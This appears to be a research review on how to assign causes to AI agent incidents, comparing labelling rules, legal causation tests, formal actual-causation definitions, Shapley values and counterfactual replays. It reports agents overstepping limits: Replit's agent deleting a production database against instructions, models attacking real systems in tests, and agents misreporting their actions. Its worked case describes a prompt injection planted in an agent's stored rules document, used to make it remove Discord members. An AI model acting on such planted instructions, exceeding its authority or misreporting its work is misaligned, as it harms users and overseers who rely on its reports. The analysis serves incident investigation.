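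Not all of the newest methods favour the earliest error. In *DeFA* (2026), a language model considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at each suspect step and whether it would have turned failure into success. When several steps qualify, the model compares how directly each explains the failure and how well the evidence supports it. In the paper's example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. DeFA matches the human label by attributing the failure to step 16 rather than step 19, which is closest to the wrong answer but only passes it on.

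### The cause closest to the agent's decision

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) apply the opposite rule to public reports of agent incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. When a report names several causes, they label the incident with the one closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes the wrong database, the label is "wrong target", even if the user's request was unclear. If an agent follows text from a web page, the label is "untrusted instruction". They also rebuilt many of the incidents in a system called ROGUE-AI to test the causes that the reports had named.

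Each label describes a different way an agent's action can lead to harm. "Instruction disregard" means the agent broke an explicit rule from its user or owner. "Manipulation" means a person or another agent persuaded or pressured it in conversation. "Unchecked authority" means it took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would have required. Labellers may use "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fits, meaning the agent did roughly what someone asked but took a step that should have needed approval.

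The rule suits a study of decisions. Wang and colleagues want to know whether current models make the same choice again in the same circumstances, so they need a label for what went wrong around that choice. The rule is also fairly easy to apply to a short news report, which usually describes what the agent did but may include little about how the company set it up.

The cause closest to the agent's decision can differ from the one closest to the harm. An approval step would come between the decision and the action taking effect, so a missing approval step is closer to the harm than anything the agent read beforehand. A reviewer working backwards from the harm would reach the missing step first, but under the ROGUE-AI rule it is the last label to consider.

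### Dominant and decisive causes

In other catalogues, the primary cause is chosen by its importance instead of its position in the sequence of events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records of incidents and demonstrated attacks. The catalogue uses ten codes from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. A record can have several codes in order, and the dominant one comes first, in the primary code field. Of the 451 records within the codes' scope, 350 have more than one code, and the average is 2.14.

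The worked case could have at least three tags. "Agent Goal Hijack" covers instructions or content from an attacker that redirect an agent. "Memory and Context Poisoning" covers corrupted information that an agent stores or retrieves and that affects its later reasoning. "Identity and Privilege Abuse" covers the misuse of authorisation. A reader could find the record under any of them.

Human curators chose some of the codes, and automatic rules later added others at the end of the list. For 175 records, the rules supplied all the codes. Unless the rules override the curators for a stated reason, a code's position may depend on when it was added as well as on how much the mechanism mattered. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the counts to rank mechanisms by how common or risky they are.

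Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in their survey of malicious attacks on agents, which is also titled *Agents of Chaos* but is separate from the study of Ash. They give each attack exactly one of eight classes according to its "decisive causal mechanism", and record the method of delivery, the target and the effects separately. Before classifying an incident that seems to combine several attacks, they split it if the mechanisms differ materially or if the attackers needed different access, entry points or triggers. They do not split it just because the attacker had several aims or did several kinds of damage.

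By that standard, the emails to Flux and the removals from the Discord server would probably count as one attack, since both relied on instructions in the constitution. That grouping is reasonable for a catalogue of attack methods, but not for explaining a particular harm.

The survey's boundary between prompt injection and memory poisoning is hard to apply to Ash. An attack counts as memory poisoning only if it needed to corrupt the agent's memory, not if the memory merely delivered the instructions. Ash's memory held a link to an outside document that contained the harmful text. If Negev could easily have sent the link again, the memory was only a means of delivery and the class is prompt injection. If the attack depended on Ash having stored the document as its own constitution, memory poisoning is the better class. To call either mechanism "decisive", the reviewer still has to work out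 whether the attack could have succeeded without it.

LiveGeo also requires a single cause, but it records when that choice is uncertain. One language model proposes possible causes of a failed run, with evidence for each. A second model, from a different company, checks each proposal against the original records and marks it as supported, insufficient or rejected. It must then select exactly one as the primary cause, and its instructions include "do not automatically select the earliest error". It should prefer the explanation with direct evidence and a clear connection to the failure. If no proposal has enough support, the model still selects the most plausible one, but marks the choice as low-confidence and does not change its earlier verdicts.

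All twelve causes that LiveGeo allows are mistakes by the agent, such as missing an update or misjudging a distance. That is fair in a benchmark where the designers have checked that each task has a solution. In a real deployment, using the same list would rule out anyone but the agent as the primary cause before the review began.

### What insurers mean by the proximate cause

An insurer generally pays only for losses that an insured event proximately caused. English courts take the proximate cause to be the effective one, which may come well before the loss. They long ago gave up the literal meaning of "proximate", which comes from the Latin for "nearest", so insurance law is not a precedent for naming the closest cause.

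The leading case is Leyland Shipping v Norwich Union (1918). In January 1915 a German submarine torpedoed the merchant ship *Ikaria* near Le Havre. She reached the harbour with a flooded hold and moored at a quay. When a gale began to knock her against the quay, the port authorities feared she would sink and block it, so they ordered her to a berth near the outer breakwater. There she touched the bottom at each low tide until her bulkheads gave way and she sank. Her owners' insurance policy covered perils of the sea but excluded the consequences of hostilities.

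The grounding came last, and the owners argued that it was a peril of the sea. The House of Lords, then the highest court, found for the insurer because the torpedo had put the ship in danger of sinking and that danger never passed. Lord Shaw wrote that the proximate cause is the one "proximate in efficiency", not the nearest in time, and he preferred to picture causation as a net rather than a chain.

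In Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (2021), the UK Supreme Court decided which businesses could claim for losses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many had policies that covered interruption from a notifiable disease within a certain distance of their premises, often 25 miles. The court rejected the insurers' argument that the local cases had made no difference because the government would have imposed the same restrictions without them. It held that the government had responded to all the cases in the country together, and that each was an equally effective cause of the restrictions. A business therefore needed to show only that there had been at least one case within the distance by the time the government acted.

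The court said that finding a proximate cause means judging whether the insured event made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of events. Human actions between the event and the loss do not normally break the connection unless they were wholly unreasonable or erratic. So under insurance law a loss can have several proximate causes, and the test for each is how effective it was in causing the loss.

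Suppose Chris had a policy that paid for damage from software malfunctions but excluded malicious acts by outsiders. The insurer would compare Negev's edits to the torpedo. Chris would reply that Ash refused about half the time, so the edits did not make the removals inevitable. The insurer could answer that Ash complied in every case once Negev reworded the rule. If a court found that the edits and Ash's malfunction were both proximate causes, the exclusion would usually prevail under English law, and Chris would get nothing. The outcome would depend on the policy's wording, which is a good reason not to copy a finding from an insurance dispute into an engineering record.

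### Both rules applied to the worked case

For the removal of members from the Discord server, the earliest controllable point depends on whose choices the reviewer is examining. The table shows the procedure applied to four parties.

| Party under review | Earliest event it could have changed | What it knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained the model | Releasing a model that could not reliably tell commands from data | Prompt injection was a familiar weakness, though nobody had a complete remedy |
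| OpenClaw's developers | Running commands without approval prompts by default | They had designed the product for one trusted operator |
| Chris and the other researchers who deployed Ash | Giving Ash broad tools in a channel shared with non-owners (factor 1) | They had invited people to try to make the agents fail |
| Ash | Agreeing to write rules for itself with a non-owner (factor 2) | It could tell its owner's account from an impostor's, at least in one channel |

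If the people who deployed Ash are in scope, factor 1 is the primary cause. They could have kept non-owners out or withheld the ability to remove people. They also knew about the exposure, since it was the purpose of the study. OpenClaw's warning against shared gateways is weaker evidence of what they knew, because the wording quoted earlier dates from after the study.

If only the agent is in scope, the primary cause is factor 2. Ash could refuse requests, and it had some means of knowing that Negev was not its owner. This choice is debatable because writing harmless rules with a stranger does no damage in itself. A reviewer who requires a clear error, not just a missed opportunity, might prefer factor 3, in which Ash stored a link to rules that someone else could still change.

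Ash's refusals complicate the matter further because each time Ash refused a rule, it showed that it could still have avoided the harm. If "unrecoverable" means that recovery was no longer possible, then neither the agreement nor the stored link was unrecoverable, and the critical step moves later, to factor 5, when Ash carried out the removals. If the word only means that Ash did not recover, factor 2 or 3 can stand. Under the strict meaning, then, a rule for finding an early cause gives nearly the same answer as a rule for finding a cause close to the harm.

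A reviewer who wants the cause closest to the agent's decision starts from the moment Ash decided to remove someone. The nearest cause was the list of banned members in the document, which Ash treated as a rule to enforce. Under the ROGUE-AI definitions, this is "untrusted instruction", the label for prompt injection. It covers both the planted text (factor 4) and Ash's obedience to it (factor 5).

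"Manipulation" is a strong alternative to "untrusted instruction". Negev talked to Ash throughout, asked it to enforce the bans, and reworded rules after Ash refused. The fact that the names came from the document favours "untrusted instruction", but where Ash gave way only after Negev had argued with it, the persuasion was at least as close to the decision as the text was. Either way, the labeller cannot choose "unchecked authority", even though there was no check between Ash's decision and the removals.

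### Where the earliest rule stops

The table has no natural first row. Before the company released the model, its researchers chose a design that processes instructions and data in the same way. Before that, other researchers published the design. Somebody controlled each of these events, and Ash would not have existed without them. The reviewer has to stop somewhere, and the order of events doesn't determine where.

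Doctors stop tracing causes at a disease, an injury or the circumstances of an accident because WHO's definition requires it, and engineers who use CWE stop when they find no further weaknesses in the product. The trace methods go back no further than the first step of the trace. This is convenient, but a labeller who uses the Who&When formula could never name factor 1, since no agent took that action at any step. Someone who read only the resulting statistics might conclude that deployments rarely cause failures, even though the method cannot identify a deployment as the cause.

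A reviewer can make the answer easier to check by stating its scope. For example, another reviewer can check the claim "The earliest point that Chris could have controlled was factor 1." If the first reviewer writes only "The root cause was the deployment," someone can reply that the real root cause was the model, the default settings, or the decision to run the study.

Early causes also explain too much, even when the reviewer states a scope. Factor 1 came before the removals, but also before most of the other failures that Shapira and colleagues report and before the occasions when the agents behaved safely. Filing all eleven failures under "deployment" would support a decision to change the deployment, but it could not explain why Ash refused an impostor in one channel and obeyed the same person in another.

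### What the closest rule leaves out

Naming the closest cause avoids an endless search for earlier causes, but it can leave out the conditions that made the agent's mistake dangerous. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held live business records, even though the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Under Wang and colleagues' definitions, the deletion could count as "instruction disregard", because the agent broke the user's rule, or as "wrong target", because it acted on the live database.

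Neither label mentions that the agent's development work and the live site shared one database. Yet the incident report attributes the failure to this sharing, and Wang and colleagues removed it in their reruns to test the report. They also advise developers to keep production credentials out of an agent's reach, but someone who read only the label would never learn about the condition this advice addresses.

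The closest visible problem can also be a symptom. In one of the Magentic-One runs, the Orchestrator wrongly concluded that a PDF had downloaded and planned its work on that assumption. Later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked an action and the Orchestrator gave an unsupported answer. Barke and colleagues' diagnostic tool attributed the failure to the filter, but their annotators attributed it to the invented download. A developer who trusted the tool would have adjusted a filter that had little to do with the problem.

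The ROGUE-AI rule also affects statistics, because it allows the label "unchecked authority" only when no other label fits. Imagine 100 incidents in which an agent took a serious action and no approval step existed. In 60 of them the agent had followed an injected instruction, in 25 it had acted on the wrong target, and in 15 no other label fit. The published table would show "unchecked authority" in 15% of incidents, although all 100 lacked an approval step. Careful labelling cannot correct this, since every labeller who follows the instructions will produce the same 15%.

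The figure for a category like this is best read as a minimum. "Unchecked authority" is still tied for the second most common cause in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, so missing checks were probably involved in many more incidents than the ones given that label. Their reruns support this, since requiring the user's confirmation as a defence prevented the harm in the replications where they tried it.

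A separate question about safeguards would help. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for the controls that were in place, and its curators enter "unknown" when a source mentions none, so that the omission is not taken as proof that a control was missing. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information about how controls performed. For most public incidents, then, a reviewer can say what the agent did just before the harm but not whether anything could have stopped it.

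## Does asking what would have happened otherwise pick out one cause?

The first or last error in a chain of events may have made no difference to the harm. A reviewer can use the but-for test to check whether the harm would have happened without a given error. The test often leaves several possible causes rather than one, and sometimes it leaves none.

### Two ways the but-for test fails

When factors enable one another, as the stored link and Negev's edits did, all of them pass the test. Many facts that no reviewer would bother to record, such as the existence of Discord, also pass. The test excludes irrelevant details but does not rank the causes.

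Overdetermination causes the opposite problem. Suppose that Negev puts a member's name on the constitution page and also asks for the removal in a chat message, and that Ash would have acted on either one alone. Taking away just one of them would not have prevented the removal, so the test implies that neither caused it, which is plainly wrong. The insurers' failed argument in the Covid-19 case had the same flaw.

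Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, produced both situations in a simulated payment system. He took episodes that a scripted program could handle without losing money, added faults such as lost or delayed messages, and then repaired one fault at a time to see whether the loss disappeared. In 126 episodes the loss required two faults together, and this method found a true cause every time. In 70 episodes either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, and the method never found a true cause. In 5.6% of 320 other episodes where message faults cost money, no single repair prevented the loss. No language model took part, so the 5.6% can't be used to estimate how often AI agents fail this way.

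### Wright's test

The standard legal example of overdetermination is a house that burns down when two fires merge, each of them large enough to destroy it. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, deals with such cases by testing whether a factor was a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS for short. He built the test on earlier work by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It has four steps:

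1. List the conditions that actually existed before the harm.
2. Find a set of them that was sufficient for the harm.
3. Take the suspected cause out of that set.
4. If the rest of the set is no longer sufficient, the suspect was a cause.

A sufficient set does not have to include everything that was present. One such set leaves out the chat message and contains the name on the page, the stored link, Ash's readiness to obey the page, and Ash's power to remove people. Without the name, this set would not produce a removal, so the name was a cause. The message was also a cause by the same reasoning, because it is needed in a different set that leaves out the page.

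The test also works for contributions too small to matter alone. Wright discusses a case in which 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek. Each discharge was trivial, but together they ruined a landowner's property, and the court held that all the owners had caused the injury. Each discharge passes the test because it was necessary to some set of discharges just large enough to cause the injury. Negev's successive rewordings may have worked the same way, if no single one would have persuaded Ash.

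Timing matters too. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, only the early fire is a cause, because the house is no longer standing when the late fire reaches it.

The weak point is the word "sufficient", which Wright never defines, according to Halpern (2014) in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Suppose someone drinks poisoned tea and dies. A set of conditions sufficient for her death might have to include that she was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote, and it is unclear where the list should stop. The same problem arises with Ash. It refused roughly half the time before Negev reworded the rule, so the link and the edit did not guarantee a removal. A set that did guarantee one might have to include the exact wording, the earlier conversation and the random choices used to generate Ash's reply.

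The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that some critics go further and argue that the test depends on reliable generalisations, which hardly exist outside inorganic physical processes. Human decisions do not follow settled patterns, and an agent whose answer changes from one run to the next poses much the same difficulty.

### Actual causation

The computer scientists Halpern and Judea Pearl use equations to state which events depend on which others. Let $C=1$ if the name is on the page, $P=1$ if Negev sends the message, and $R=1$ if Ash removes the member. If either the name or the message is enough for Ash to remove the member, the equation is $R=\max(C,P)$. If Ash had needed both, it would be $R=\min(C,P)$. An analyst can then change one variable and recalculate those that depend on it.

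Their definition of an "actual cause" has three conditions. The suspected cause and the harm must both have happened. Changing the cause must prevent the harm in some permitted variation of the circumstances. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts, so "Negev edited the page and sneezed" does not count as a cause. The hard part is deciding which variations to permit.

Write $\varphi$ for the harm, $X$ for the suspected cause, $x$ for its actual value and $x'$ for another value it could have had. Let $W$ be a group of other variables and $w$ the values the analyst gives them. The original definition, from 2001, requires that some choice of $W$, $w$ and $x'$ satisfies

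$$[X\leftarrow x',\,W\leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

In words, if $X$ had been $x'$ and $W$ had been $w$, the harm would not have happened. Here $w$ may differ from what really happened. To keep this freedom from making almost anything a cause, the definition adds a second requirement. Let $Z'$ be any selection of the variables outside $W$, and $z$ their actual values. Then

$$[X\leftarrow x,\,W\leftarrow w,\,Z'\leftarrow z]\;\varphi$$

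must hold for every such selection. Putting $X$ back to its actual value must bring the harm back, even if the analyst also holds any of those other variables at the values they really had.

We can test whether the name on the page is a cause by supposing that Negev sent no message, so $P=0$. The removal then happens if the name is on the page and not otherwise. The name is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the message.

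Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, keeps the first formula but lets an analyst freeze the variables in $W$ only at their actual values, which makes the second requirement unnecessary. Negev did send the message, so $P$ can only be frozen at 1, and Ash then removes the member with or without the name on the page. Neither factor is a cause by itself. Changing both prevents the removal, so the cause is the pair, $C=1$ and $P=1$, and each is "part of a cause". When both factors are necessary, the modified definition counts each as a cause by itself.

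Freezing variables also helps when one possible cause takes effect before the other. Suppose Ash acts on the page first, and the message arrives after the member has gone. The model needs two more variables, $R_C=1$ if Ash removes the member because of the page and $R_P=1$ if Ash does so because of the message. $R_P$ was 0. If the analyst freezes it at 0 and deletes the name from the page, nobody is removed, so the page was a cause. Deleting the message makes no difference whatever else the analyst freezes, so the message was not a cause.

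The modified definition can still give an answer that a court would dislike. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it took 50, only the two together are the cause. If it took 80, the larger polluter alone is the cause, although a court would typically want to count the smaller one as a contributor. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and he judges his by how useful it is.

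All these definitions depend on which variables the analyst includes. In Sharma's simulation, one method could change only the program's decisions and had no variable for a lost message, so it attributed every loss caused by message faults, a total of $114,383.40, to the program. For the same reason, the Who&When formula cannot identify a deployment as the cause.

### Degree of responsibility

An actual cause either is one or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends directly on the factor. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

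$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and a factor that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was critical, so $k=0$ and each of those voters scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote becomes critical, and each voter scores $1/6$.

When Ash would have acted on either the page or the message, each becomes critical after one change, deleting the other, so each scores $1/2$. When both are necessary, each scores 1. The scores don't divide up a fixed total, so if all six factors in the worked case were necessary, all six would score 1, and the scores would not help a reviewer choose a primary cause.

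The scale also ignores the size of each contribution. Halpern imagines one voter who controls 1,000 votes and can split them between candidates, and another who has one vote. If both support the winner, the second voter still scores $1/2$, because one change to how the first voter splits the 1,000 votes can make the second voter's vote critical. Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests variants that weight the variables.

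Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected given what it knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one of their rifles has the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of $1/10$. An owner who opened a channel knowing that strangers would try to manipulate the agent would be more to blame than one who had good reason to think the channel was private, even if opening it did the same damage.

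It is unclear how well the scale matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, describes experiments in which the scale predicted people's judgements better than a simple counterfactual model did. A more recent study, cited in the HANSARD paper below, found that no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements.

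### Applying the definition to groups of agents

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a system for investigating harm by groups of agents. They worry about attribution laundering, their term for spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single agent passes the but-for test. Suppose Ash and Flux both have orders to remove a member. Ash does it, but Flux would have done it if Ash had not, so Ash fails the test.

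HANSARD would replay the recorded run without Ash's action and leave Flux free to respond. Flux removes the member, so Ash appears to have made no difference. HANSARD would then replay the run with Flux held to what it did in the recorded run, which was nothing, and this time the member stays. Because agents can behave differently from run to run, HANSARD would repeat the process many times and estimate how much suppressing Ash's action lowers the probability of harm. Ash counts as a cause if the lower end of the 95% interval for that estimate is above a threshold that the investigators publish with the finding.

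This is Halpern's modified definition with replays in place of equations. Investigators also report how many agents they had to pin, which is one in this example. They do not turn that number into a degree of responsibility, because $k$ counts variables changed from their actual values, and pinning keeps variables at those values. If the search finds no cause, they report the largest number of agents they tried pinning and do not treat the result as clearing anyone.

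Pinning does not help if Ash and Flux both sent the removal command at the same moment and either command was enough. Pinning Flux to what it really did would leave the harm in place. For such cases Sardianos and colleagues propose a "synergy residual". Let $v(G)$ be the fall in the probability of harm when investigators suppress every agent in group $G$, and let $N$ be the whole group. Then

$$\rho=\frac{v(N)-\sum_{a\in N}v(\{a\})}{v(N)}$$

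If either agent alone was enough to cause the harm, suppressing one removes none of the risk and suppressing both removes all of it, so $\rho=(1-0)/1=1$. If both were necessary, suppressing either removes all the risk, so $\rho=(1-2)/1=-1$. A value near 1 therefore indicates that the combination caused the harm and that no single agent could have prevented it by holding back.

HANSARD is a design that nobody has tested on incidents. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that replays may be unreliable when a company changes its model without notice, and that they have not calibrated $\rho$. A company that runs spare agents for reliability would also produce the pattern they associate with laundering.

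### An invented example with three factors

Real failures rarely fit neatly into cases where both causes are needed or either one is enough. The invented numbers below give the chance that an agent does a particular harm under different combinations of injection ($I$), authority confusion ($A$) and poor self-knowledge ($S$).

| Factors present | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| $I$ only | 0.10 |
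| $A$ only | 0 |
| $S$ only | 0 |
| $I$ and $A$ | 0.50 |
| $I$ and $S$ | 0.30 |
| $A$ and $S$ | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.90 |

With all three factors present, the chance of failure is 0.90. Removing only injection lowers it to 0.10, a reduction of 0.80. Removing only authority confusion lowers it to 0.30, a reduction of 0.60, and removing only poor self-knowledge lowers it to 0.50, a reduction of 0.40. These reductions add up to 1.80, twice the original risk. Much of the risk exists only when factors combine, and removing any factor in a combination removes the same risk, so the sum counts it more than once. It would therefore be wrong to report that injection caused 0.80 of the 0.90 and then look for the causes of the remaining 0.10.

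A reviewer who must give one label could still use these reductions. When several errors contribute and no single correction would fully recover the right outcome, *DCFA*, the method for finding decisive errors mentioned earlier, names the error whose correction reduces the failure most. Here that is injection. This is a reasonable compromise because it gives one answer without assuming that the error did all the damage. It gives no answer when either of two errors was enough to cause the failure, since both reductions are then zero. DCFA also relies on a language model's judgement of what a correction would have changed, so the reductions it compares are not measured.

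The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the 0.90 into parts that do add up. To calculate it, we add the factors one at a time and credit each with the resulting increase in risk. Each factor's credit depends on the order, so we average it over all six orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to $I$ | Credit to $A$ | Credit to $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I$, $A$, $S$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
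| $I$, $S$, $A$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| $A$, $I$, $S$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| $A$, $S$, $I$ | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| $S$, $I$, $A$ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| $S$, $A$, $I$ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.283 | 0.183 |

In the top row, for example, injection raises the risk from 0 to 0.10, authority confusion then raises it to 0.50, and poor self-knowledge to 0.90. The averages add up to 0.90, apart from rounding. Injection has the largest share, a little under half.

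That does not make injection the best thing to fix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reliable protection from injection would take 20 days of engineering, a rule that the agent accepts orders only from its owner would take 2, and better tracking of the agent's own state would take 4. Suppose also that each repair removes its factor completely, and that the owner will accept a risk of up to 0.35. The rule about orders lowers the risk to 0.30, so it is the quickest repair that meets the target, even though the factor it removes, authority confusion, has a smaller share than injection. Adding better tracking leaves only injection and lowers the risk to 0.10. Together, these two repairs take six days and reach the same risk as 20 days of work on injection.

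Shapley values also hide a difference that matters for repairs. The next table compares the methods for two factors that together make the harm certain.

| Method | Both factors needed | Either factor enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both pass | Neither passes |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Original definition of actual cause | Both are causes | Both are causes |
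| Modified definition | Both are causes | Only the pair is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Synergy residual | −1 | 1 |

An engineer who knew only that each factor had half the credit for the harm could not tell whether to fix one or both. Fixing one prevents the harm if both factors were needed to cause it, but if either was enough on its own, the engineer has to fix both.

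Calculating the shares also takes many replays. Sharma needed an average of 280.1 replays per episode for Shapley values, compared with 2.3 to find the smallest set of faults that removed the loss when repaired together. The smallest set is the better choice for a reviewer who only wants to know what to fix.

### Why people still name one cause

People still talk about "the" cause. As Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré thought that people pick it out according to two principles. The first is abnormality. A fire needs oxygen, but people usually blame a short circuit, because oxygen is normally present. In a laboratory that carefully keeps oxygen out, they might well blame the oxygen. The second principle is choice. People give special weight to a voluntary act intended to bring about the result, even if the act was quite predictable.

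Legal scholars disagree about whether judges follow these principles. Jane Stapleton, whom Summers quotes, calls judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan". Summers thinks experimental psychology supports both principles. If so, they describe fairly well how people outside court choose a cause, even if judges don't follow them.

Negev's edits easily satisfy the choice principle, but whether they were abnormal depends on the setting. In a private office, it would be abnormal for a stranger to rewrite an agent's rules. In the study, the researchers were there to make agents fail, so an attack was normal, and the abnormal factor might be Ash's compliance or the lack of an approval step. The same could be true of any agent that reads public web pages, because its owner should expect planted instructions there.

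Germund Hesslow offered a different explanation in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988), which is that people pick the factor that distinguishes the case from whatever they are comparing it with. If a reviewer compares the day of the removals with an ordinary day on the same server, Negev's edits stand out. If the comparison is with an agent that read the same page and refused, the difference lies in Ash. If it is with a deployment that kept strangers away from the agent's tools, the difference lies in the study's set-up. Two reviewers can therefore agree on every fact and still name different causes because they are making different comparisons.

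Halpern makes a related point with the example of a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. Most people may blame the drinking, a road engineer may focus on a sharp bend, and a politician may focus on the legal drinking age. Each of them may draw a useful lesson from the death.

Experiments suggest that broken rules strongly influence which cause people choose. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) gave 18 students a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own, though in practice both groups take pens. One morning an assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. The students rated whether each person had caused the problem, from −3 (not at all) to 3 (fully). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.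 Both had taken a pen, which was equally common in the two groups, but only the professor had broken a rule.

The study was small, and some students may have understood "caused" as "was to blame for", but later work found related effects. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), argued that people more readily imagine an abnormal event going differently, which makes it seem more of a cause. Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, in *Causal Superseding* (2015), found that when one person broke a rule, participants also saw the other person as less of a cause. Thomas Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength* (2017), found that breaking a rule made an act seem more of a cause when both acts were needed for the outcome, but less of one when either was enough.

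These participants were judging short stories, not agent traces, but the findings suggest that when an incident has an attacker, reviewers will tend to name the attack as the primary cause. They will also tend to underrate the deployment and the agent's confusion about authority, even if the harm needed all three. This bias should weaken, or even reverse, if reviewers believe the agent would have done the same harm without the attack. A reviewer can check for the bias by imagining that a colleague had put the same names on the page by mistake. If the reviewer would then change the primary cause from injection to the missing approval step, the attacker's intent has influenced the label, because the text, the agent's response and the available repairs are the same in both cases.

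## Can rerunning the agent show which factor mattered?

Reviewers who apply the but-for test to a trace have to imagine what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A counterfactual replay lets them try it out. They rerun the agent from a recorded or rebuilt state with one factor changed, in four steps:

1. Restore the agent's situation at a chosen moment, including its messages, memory, files and tools.
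2. Let the agent continue many times, and count how often it does the harm.
3. Restore the same situation, change one factor, and repeat the runs.
4. Compare the two harm rates.

In the worked case, a reviewer could restore Ash to its state just before Negev asked it to enforce the bans, and rerun it from there. Half the runs would keep the table of banned members, and the other half would replace it with harmless text of the same length. If Ash removed someone in 60% of the runs with the table and 10% of the runs without it (invented figures), the table raised the risk of a removal by 50 percentage points.

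### Why one rerun proves little

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent in the same state can act differently each time. Ash at first refused about half of the constitution's instructions. If a reviewer deleted the table, reran Ash once and got a refusal, Ash might have had an even chance of refusing with the table in place too.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation by running six agent set-ups ten times each on programming tasks. A set-up's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

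A rerun can make an agent appear to affect a result that it could not have affected. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a team of agents that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. Its developers removed one agent at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. The removed agents act only after the ranking is complete, so removing them could not have changed it. The ranking scores still changed because each rerun generated a new ranking.

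Chance can also make an agent look safer than it is. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity tests in which its models had internet access by mistake and attacked real systems. One model stopped its attack after working out that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

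### How ROGUE-AI tests a reported cause

Wang and colleagues used replays to test published accounts of agent incidents. They treat each report as a claim that an agent with a given task, in an environment containing a hazard, took an action that caused a harm. In the Replit case, the task was to fix a bug during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. The hazard was a set of software tests that used the production database. The action was running those tests, and the harm was the loss of production records.

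If the report is right, an agent built on model $M$ should do the harm more often with the hazard than without it:

$$\tau_M=\Pr[h\mid do(H)]-\Pr[h\mid do(\neg H)]$$

Here $do(H)$ means that the experimenter introduces the hazard instead of looking for cases where it was already present. Companies that let tests touch live data may be careless in other ways too, so simply comparing companies would mix the effect of the hazard with the effects of that other carelessness.

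The second term comes from a matched control, a copy of the rebuilt incident that lacks only the hazard. In the Replit rebuild, the agent has a file showing that the test and production versions share one database. The tests begin by recreating a table in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. A program checks the database for harm afterwards, because agents often misreport what they have done.

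Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid replication:

| Condition | What it requires | In the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some course of action causes the harm | A deliberately reckless script wipes the records |
| Harm needs the hazard | Nothing the agent does in the control causes the harm | The same script does no damage there |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Only the tests' database changes |
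| Natural path | An ordinary way of doing the task meets the hazard | Programmers normally run tests after a repair |
| Fidelity | Every element comes from the report or its sources, with neutral defaults for gaps | The builder adds no extra rule, hint or pressure |

If the rebuild meets the conditions of reachability, necessity and minimal difference, the gap between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuild. Whether the rebuild still represents the reported incident depends on the other two conditions, natural path and fidelity.

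The tested models wiped the records in about half of the Replit incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate in the incident sessions differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in its six main sessions or in 60 repeats. The hazard the report named was real, but it led to damage only with some models.

### Results across 108 replications

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models three times in each condition. Depending on the model, agents did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions.

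Under a statistical test, 32 replications then counted as "supported", meaning that chance was unlikely to explain the difference in harm between incident and control sessions, even after a correction for testing so many replications. Before that correction, a replication would only just pass if four of 15 incident sessions ended in harm and none of 15 control sessions did. Another 23 replications were "suggestive", with some harm but too little to pass, and two had no finished control session.

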